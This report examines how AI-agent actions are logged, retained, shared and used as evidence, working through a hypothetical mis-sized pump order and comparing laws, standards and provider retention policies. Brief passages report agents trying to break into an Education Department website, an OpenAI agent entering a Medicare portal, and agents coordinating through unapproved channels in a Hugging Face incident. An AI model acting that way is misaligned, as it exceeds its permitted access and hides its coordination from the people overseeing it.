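NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols for agents, and fund and carry out research on agent security and identity. The NCCoE published its concept paper on agent identity the same month, and a separate request for information on agent security closed in March. Most of the initiative's output so far appears to be consultation. It has not produced a log format, and NIST has no power to impose one on private companies.

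NIST's security controls carry more weight, because US federal agencies have to use them. Its catalogue, SP 800-53, includes a family of controls for audit logs, which require each entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that would adapt the catalogue to AI, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Neither agent overlay was finished when the standards initiative began.

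AU-16, "Cross-Organizational Audit Logging", is already in the catalogue and fits the pump order very well. Under it, organisations agree on how to coordinate audit information that passes between them. One optional enhancement preserves the identity of the person behind a request as the request moves from one organisation to the next. Another has organisations share audit information under an agreement. But NIST did not include AU-16 in its standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an agency has to apply it only if someone specifically selects it. An overlay for multi-agent systems could include AU-16, so no new control would be needed.

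US federal agencies must also keep logs for longer than the AI Act requires. In a 2021 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget told them to keep most security logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. The Education Department could use logs like these to look for the agents that Transluce says tried to break into the department's website. But in 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed the deadline for the memorandum's most advanced level of logging.

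No general US federal law requires private companies to log their AI agents' actions, although sector rules can in effect require it. For example, brokers can meet the SEC's record-keeping rules by keeping an audit trail of every change to a record, including who made it and when. If a broker's AI agent placed an order, those rules could cover the record of the order, but not necessarily the prompt that led to it.

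### Singapore, China and laws on incidents

Singapore has gone further than most governments in writing guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks beforehand, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, department or supervising agent, and monitoring risky actions such as payments most closely. It also encourages companies to divide responsibility by contract among the suppliers of the model, the agent and the tools. A, B and C could follow this advice in the contracts they already have. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't set a log format or a minimum retention period.

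Some general laws cover counterparties as well as operators. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, which include most organisations with a website, to keep network logs for at least six months. The 2024 rules under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, require cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital companies to log security events and synchronise their clocks so that entries from different systems can be compared. These laws would be more useful than the AI Act for a case like Medicare, where the weakest records were probably on the counterparty's side. However, they still produce ordinary server logs, which don't record the delegation chain or show whether a visitor was an agent.

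No law enacted by December 2026 appears to include a logging duty specifically for AI agents, although one of the many AI bills legislatures have considered may well have proposed it. Recent US state laws focus on incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Medicare access would probably not have qualified. OpenAI therefore had some basis for complaining that there was no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour.

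### Duties to match a counterparty's records

None of these AI laws, standards or frameworks requires an operator's log to agree with a counterparty's. Such duties do exist in finance. The Consolidated Audit Trail makes both sides of a handover report it, and the EU's rules on privately traded derivatives, known as EMIR, make the two parties compare their records directly:

1. Before trading, the parties agree on how they will reconcile their portfolios.
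2. Both report each trade under a shared transaction identifier.
3. They compare the main terms at intervals that depend on how many contracts they have open with each other. Larger firms with 500 or more must do so every business day, those with 51 to 499 every week, and those with fewer every quarter.
4. They follow an agreed procedure to resolve differences. Financial firms must tell their regulator about disputes over more than €15 million that last at least 15 business days.

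This is a better model for agents than a central database, because each pair of companies compares only the records they share. It would be excessive for a few purchases a month, but software could compare thousands of agents' orders overnight at little cost.

Even so, daily reconciliation might not have caught the extra zero. If the quantity changed inside B, A and B would agree on 40 pumps, B and C would agree on 400, and both comparisons would pass. Only B could catch the error without seeing somebody else's records.

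## Who stores the logs and who may read them

If the quantity changed inside B, the log that explains the change belongs to B, which may have no duty to show it to A or C. An investigator can be unable to get even a complete, unaltered log. Its owner may refuse to hand it over, or may have promised a customer to keep it secret. The company holding it may have deleted it on schedule, or may be in a country where A can't easily go to court. The model provider has the most useful copy outside B, but that copy is often the first to be deleted.

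### How long model providers keep prompts

Model providers store prompts mainly to catch misuse, and they delete most of them quickly. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for its API, and *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for the company's strongest models. Google's *Additional usage policies* gives 55 days for the Gemini API; Google's cloud platform has separate terms. The Gemini API figure dates from May 2026, Anthropic's standard figure from June, and the rest from November.

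| Service | What the provider keeps by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | The agent's saved state | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's strongest models, such as Fable 5.2 | Prompts and replies | At least 30 days |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and replies | 55 days |
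| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts that look suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days |

There are exceptions for misuse. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An order for too many pumps would not set off such a classifier, so a provider is more likely to have kept the prompts from an attempted fraud than those from an honest mistake.

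Even under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider may have data to hand over. OpenAI's hosted agents aren't eligible, so their saved state remains until the customer deletes it. Anthropic still keeps its classifiers' results. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells customers to take specific steps in several areas to achieve zero retention. An investigator should ask for B's settings as well as its contract, because a copy may exist that B doesn't know about.

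M may also be the wrong company to ask. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Any retained prompts stay in that company's cloud (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*).

### What is left after 30 days

Incidents often take longer than a month to surface. If an ordinary customer, rather than OpenAI, had run the agent that entered the Medicare portal on 19 June, a provider's 30-day copy of the prompts would have expired on 19 July and a 55-day copy on 13 August, both before the news reached Services Australia's inbox on 10 September. A 90-day copy would have lasted until 17 September, five days before the agency first asked OpenAI for details.

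Much longer retention periods can also be too short. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. Microsoft suspected that the key had leaked two years earlier, but it no longer had logs that could show the theft because of its retention policies.

B's agent ordered the pumps on 1 December. If A's warehouse doesn't open the crates until January, an investigator could expect to find roughly this:

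| Record | Holder | Status in January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | M | Deleted, or never stored |
| Prompts in the harness logs | A and B | Depends on each company's settings |
| Catalogue page as the agent read it | B, perhaps C | Gone unless someone saved a copy |
| Requests to the order service | C | Depends on C's settings |
| Order, invoice and payment | A, B, C and their banks | Kept for years for tax and accounting |
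| Hashes of log entries | A transparency log, if B used one | Kept |

The surviving business records would show that B ordered and paid for 400 pumps, which nobody disputes. The records that could explain why are the most likely to have been lost. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, therefore advises operators to save the full prompt themselves before each call to the model.

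### When the operator holds the only copy

Throughout 2026, providers tried to reconcile safety monitoring with customers' wish for confidentiality. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5 in June because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models on those terms.

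Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that stores prompts and replies in cloud storage controlled by the customer and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search them for suspicious patterns and send the customer alerts that contain no prompts or replies. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar system, in which OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity. Google also keeps the logs for its one designated "frontier" model inside the customer's environment.

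For the pump order, this would be an improvement in one way, because B would have every prompt and could keep them for years. But an investigator could no longer check B's copy against one at M, as Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against a provider's.

M could easily fix this by signing each reply together with a hash of the prompt before handing the data over. M would keep no content, and an investigator could still check B's copy against the signature. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer this.

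### The conflict with data protection law

Longer retention reduces the privacy of the people in the logs. The record of the pump order contains the buyer's name and messages, and perhaps remarks about colleagues or suppliers. If the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, B needs a legal basis for keeping this information. B will probably rely on its "legitimate interest" in security and in settling disputes, which it must weigh against the buyer's interests. B may keep only what it needs for that purpose, and only for as long as necessary. In many cases, the buyer can ask B to erase the information.

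Nobody knows on 1 December which order will go wrong, so to have this order's prompts in January, B must keep the prompts from every order. A possible future need is a weak argument for storing thousands of people's messages indefinitely.

Other provisions of the GDPR help investigations. B can refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. The buyer can also require B to keep data that B would otherwise delete if the buyer needs it for a legal claim, and might well do so if A accused them of typing the extra zero. People can also ask for copies of their own data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer of a Finnish bank could learn from the bank's logs when and why staff had consulted his data, though generally not which employees had done so.

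A reasonable compromise is to delete in stages. B could keep full prompts for six months, then remove the text and keep only the identifiers, times, quantities and hashes. It would suspend deletion for any order in dispute. B should adjust the six-month period to how long mistakes take to surface in its business, and write down its reasons.

### Trade secrets and trace identifiers

These logs also contain companies' secrets. B's prompts might include the highest price A would pay for a pump. C needs to see the quantity to settle the dispute, but seeing the whole prompt would give it an advantage over A in later negotiations.

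Even an identifier can reveal details of a workflow. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the audit context one company passes to another reveals that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is, who took part earlier and how the steps fit together. They note that people already use similar data from software monitoring to profile accounts and scout targets.

Suppose B's agent asks C and a rival supplier, D, for quotes under the same trace identifier. If C and D compared their logs, they would see that they were bidding for the same job and could agree to keep the price high. An investigator would also use the identifier to find out which requests belonged together.

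### Technical protections and what they cost

#### Registering only a hash

B can put a hash of each entry in a transparency log and keep the content to itself. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow this, since many more people may be able to read the log than took part in the conversation. An investigator can check an entry against its hash if B later produces it, but if B has deleted the entry, the hash proves only that it existed.

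B can add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing so that nobody can guess the quantity from the hash. B must then keep the salt, because nobody can check the entry without it. If B later has to erase the buyer's details, it can delete both the entry and the salt, leaving a hash that is of little use to anyone. The GDPR may still apply to that hash. In its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board cautions that a hash of personal data may itself be personal data.

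Registration also reveals that something happened at a particular time, so a competitor who could watch B's registrations might count B's orders. B could hide the number by registering one combined hash per hour, but the receipt would then no longer help show whether B wrote an entry one minute or 50 minutes after the order.

#### Encrypting entries for a named auditor

B could instead give C or a third party a full copy of its log that only one auditor can open, so that B could not destroy the evidence by deleting its own copy. B's software would encrypt each entry with a new key, then encrypt that key with the auditor's public key.

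However, the companies have to choose the auditor before they know what will go wrong, and a court may want a different expert. If the auditor loses the private key, nobody can read the entries, and a thief who copies it can read them all. Splitting the key between three organisations, so that any two can open the log together, reduces both risks but makes each investigation slower. C also can't tell whether B has encrypted the real order or nonsense, so the auditor would need to open a random sample from time to time.

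#### A different pseudonym for each counterparty

A could call its buyer `p-71` in messages to B, and B could call the same person `q-38` in messages to C. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that companies could also use different trace identifiers for different recipients when the recipients don't need to match them. C and D would then have no shared identifiers to compare.

An investigator would need A's list to connect the buyer to `p-71` and B's list to connect `p-71` to `q-38`. If B refused to share its list, or had never passed on an identifier, the investigator could not trace C's entries back to the buyer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also propose encrypting the common identifier so that only an auditor can read it. This seems better for investigations because it hides the link from C but keeps it available to the auditor.

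Pseudonyms may reduce C's legal duties. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The data would still be personal data for A.

#### Disclosing selected fields

With selective disclosure, B signs a list of salted hashes, one for each field, and later reveals only the fields it chooses. SD-JWT, an IETF standard, does this for tokens in the widely used JWT format. With made-up values, B's entry might look like this:

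```
Signed by B on 1 December        Shown to C in January
time            5c1d...          14:03:22, with its salt
quantity        a90e...          400, with its salt
customer        77b2...
highest price   e3f4...
```

C hashes "400" with its salt and finds the result, `a90e...`, in the signed list, which confirms that 400 was the quantity in B's original entry without revealing anything about A's highest price.

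This works well if the parties disagree about a few facts. It is much less useful for finding out why B's agent ordered 400, because the explanation could be in any sentence of a long prompt, and B would decide which sentences to reveal. Courts have an older solution for such cases. They let only the other side's lawyers and independent experts read the confidential material. An expert could read B's whole prompt and report on the pumps without telling C the price.

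### Four ways to arrange custody

The companies also have to decide where the entries themselves will be:

| Who holds the logs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company keeps its own | Sensitive data spreads least | B can refuse, delete or go bankrupt |
| The orchestrating company keeps them all | An investigator has one place to look | That company may be the suspect |
| A neutral third party keeps them | No party to the dispute can edit them | Everyone must agree on it, pay for it and trust its security |
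| A public investigator can demand them | Refusal is no longer an option | The investigator can get only what others have kept |

Separate custody is the usual arrangement and the cheapest. A contract can address some of its weaknesses. For example, A could require B to keep its logs for a year, suspend deletion on request and deliver the relevant entries within ten days.

#### The Singapore Consensus

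The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of auditing among several parties. Developers build the logging, which should record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Deployers configure the logging and protect it from tampering. When several agents work together, keeping the trail coherent across organisations "falls to whoever operates the orchestration layer", the software that divides a job among agents and collects the results.

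This is sensible when one company coordinates all the agents. If B ran a sourcing agent, a pricing agent and a payment agent from three suppliers, only B would see every handover.

The pump order doesn't have a single orchestrator. A's software delegated a job to B and may never have had any information about C. B's software chose C, but didn't have the buyer's conversation with A's agent. If B counted as the orchestrator because it was in the middle, the company most likely to have made the mistake would be responsible for the coherence of the evidence. In the Medicare case, OpenAI ran the agent but could not make the portal's logs coherent with its own, because Services Australia didn't know it was taking part. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exchanged messages through unapproved channels, so OpenAI's official orchestration software might have missed part of the coordination.

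Bengio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their report that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, and that failures spreading between agents call for measures that no party can take alone. They may have had simpler deployments in mind when they wrote their one-line guidance on audit trails. Adapting it to chains could mean making each company responsible for the handovers it starts. A would make sure its record connected to B's, and B would do the same with C.

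#### Third parties and public investigators

A neutral custodian makes most sense for storing encrypted copies. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs are targets for attack because they may contain sensitive inputs, and a custodian with readable logs from hundreds of companies would be an especially attractive target. If the custodian held only ciphertext and someone else held the key, an attacker would have to break into both to read the logs.

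After a US plane crash, a public investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, can take possession of the flight recorders. The law restricts its release of cockpit audio and bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to cooperate. A similar body for AI agents could find out why B's agent ordered 400, but A might need separate evidence to get its money back.

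The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the theft of Microsoft's key, could not compel anyone to provide documents and relied on companies' cooperation. Under Article 21 of the EU's AI Act, authorities can demand a provider's logs for a high-risk system if the provider controls them. That power would not cover a purchasing agent, and no country appears to have created an investigator with such powers for AI agents in general.

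### Turning a log into evidence

#### Stopping the deletion

As soon as A notices the extra pumps, it should ask B and C in writing to stop deleting records. US federal courts expect a company to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it can foresee a lawsuit. If the company loses records that cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before it can tell a jury to assume they were unfavourable. B would therefore probably face no penalty if its harness log had expired on schedule before anyone complained.

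A should also ask B to contact M, because B is M's customer and M may not discuss the account with anyone else. If that fails, a court order might work. When Google began keeping logs for 55 days in December 2024, it told customers that it might also use them for legally required disclosures. Willison said this sounded as though somebody could subpoena the logs.

In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order applied until late September. It covered API customers on ordinary terms, but OpenAI said it did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had nothing of theirs to preserve.

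#### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the record of who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. For B's log, an investigator would typically do the following:

1. Export the entries from well before the order until well after it, in their original format, and note the software version and the clock's accuracy.
2. Compute a hash of the exported file, and record who made the copy, when and from which machine.
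3. Seal that file and work only on a duplicate.
4. Record every later handover and everyone who opens the file.

These steps protect the log only after collection. To show that B didn't edit the log in December, the investigator needs B's earlier hashes or receipts. The last step matters inside companies too. For example, when Anthropic's approved reviewers read a retained conversation, the company records their access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

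#### Authentication in court

A party that offers a log as evidence has to show that the log is what they claim it is. In US federal courts, a qualified person can do this with a written certificate and may not need to testify. One rule covers records from a system that produces accurate results, and another covers copies that someone has verified, usually by comparing hashes. The other side can still challenge the certificate, for instance by pointing out that B's gateway was dropping entries that week.

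The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements that people made outside court. Courts have often held that it doesn't apply to data a machine generates by itself, such as the time of an order. It does apply to what people write, so the buyer's message asking for 40 pumps may need an exception, such as the one for routine business records. The agent's written reasoning is harder to classify, because no person wrote it but it isn't a simple measurement either. In August 2025 a US judicial committee published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. Under that rule, a court might question the method behind an investigator's 100 replays of the order as it would question an expert's method.

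Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen if courts trust machine records too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely based on shortfalls reported by an accounting system called Horizon. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants had little access to the records that might have revealed a fault. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. If C sued A over unpaid pumps, C would be in a similar position to the Post Office unless A could examine C's order system as well as its printouts.

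Under EU law, courts make a more limited presumption, that a timestamp from an officially "qualified" service is accurate and that the data attached to it hasn't changed. B would gain this presumption for its log entries at little cost.

#### Records in another country

If A is in Germany, B in Britain and M in the United States, a German court would normally have to request foreign records through the Hague Evidence Convention. These requests often take months, and a log kept for only 30 days would be deleted by then. The companies can avoid most of this by signing contracts that name one court or arbitrator and require every company to hand over its logs.

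The police have faster methods. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, a country preparing a formal request for data can ask the other country to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have also been able to order certain online services elsewhere in the EU to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It is unclear how many model providers count as such services.

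Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. Since 2024, an agreement between Australia and the United States has let Australian authorities request data about serious crimes directly from American companies. But it bars orders that target US persons, including companies, so it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's logs of its own agent. Investigators would have to use the mutual legal assistance treaty, which is slower and is for criminal cases. An agency that only wanted to find out what had happened to its server would have to ask OpenAI for the logs.
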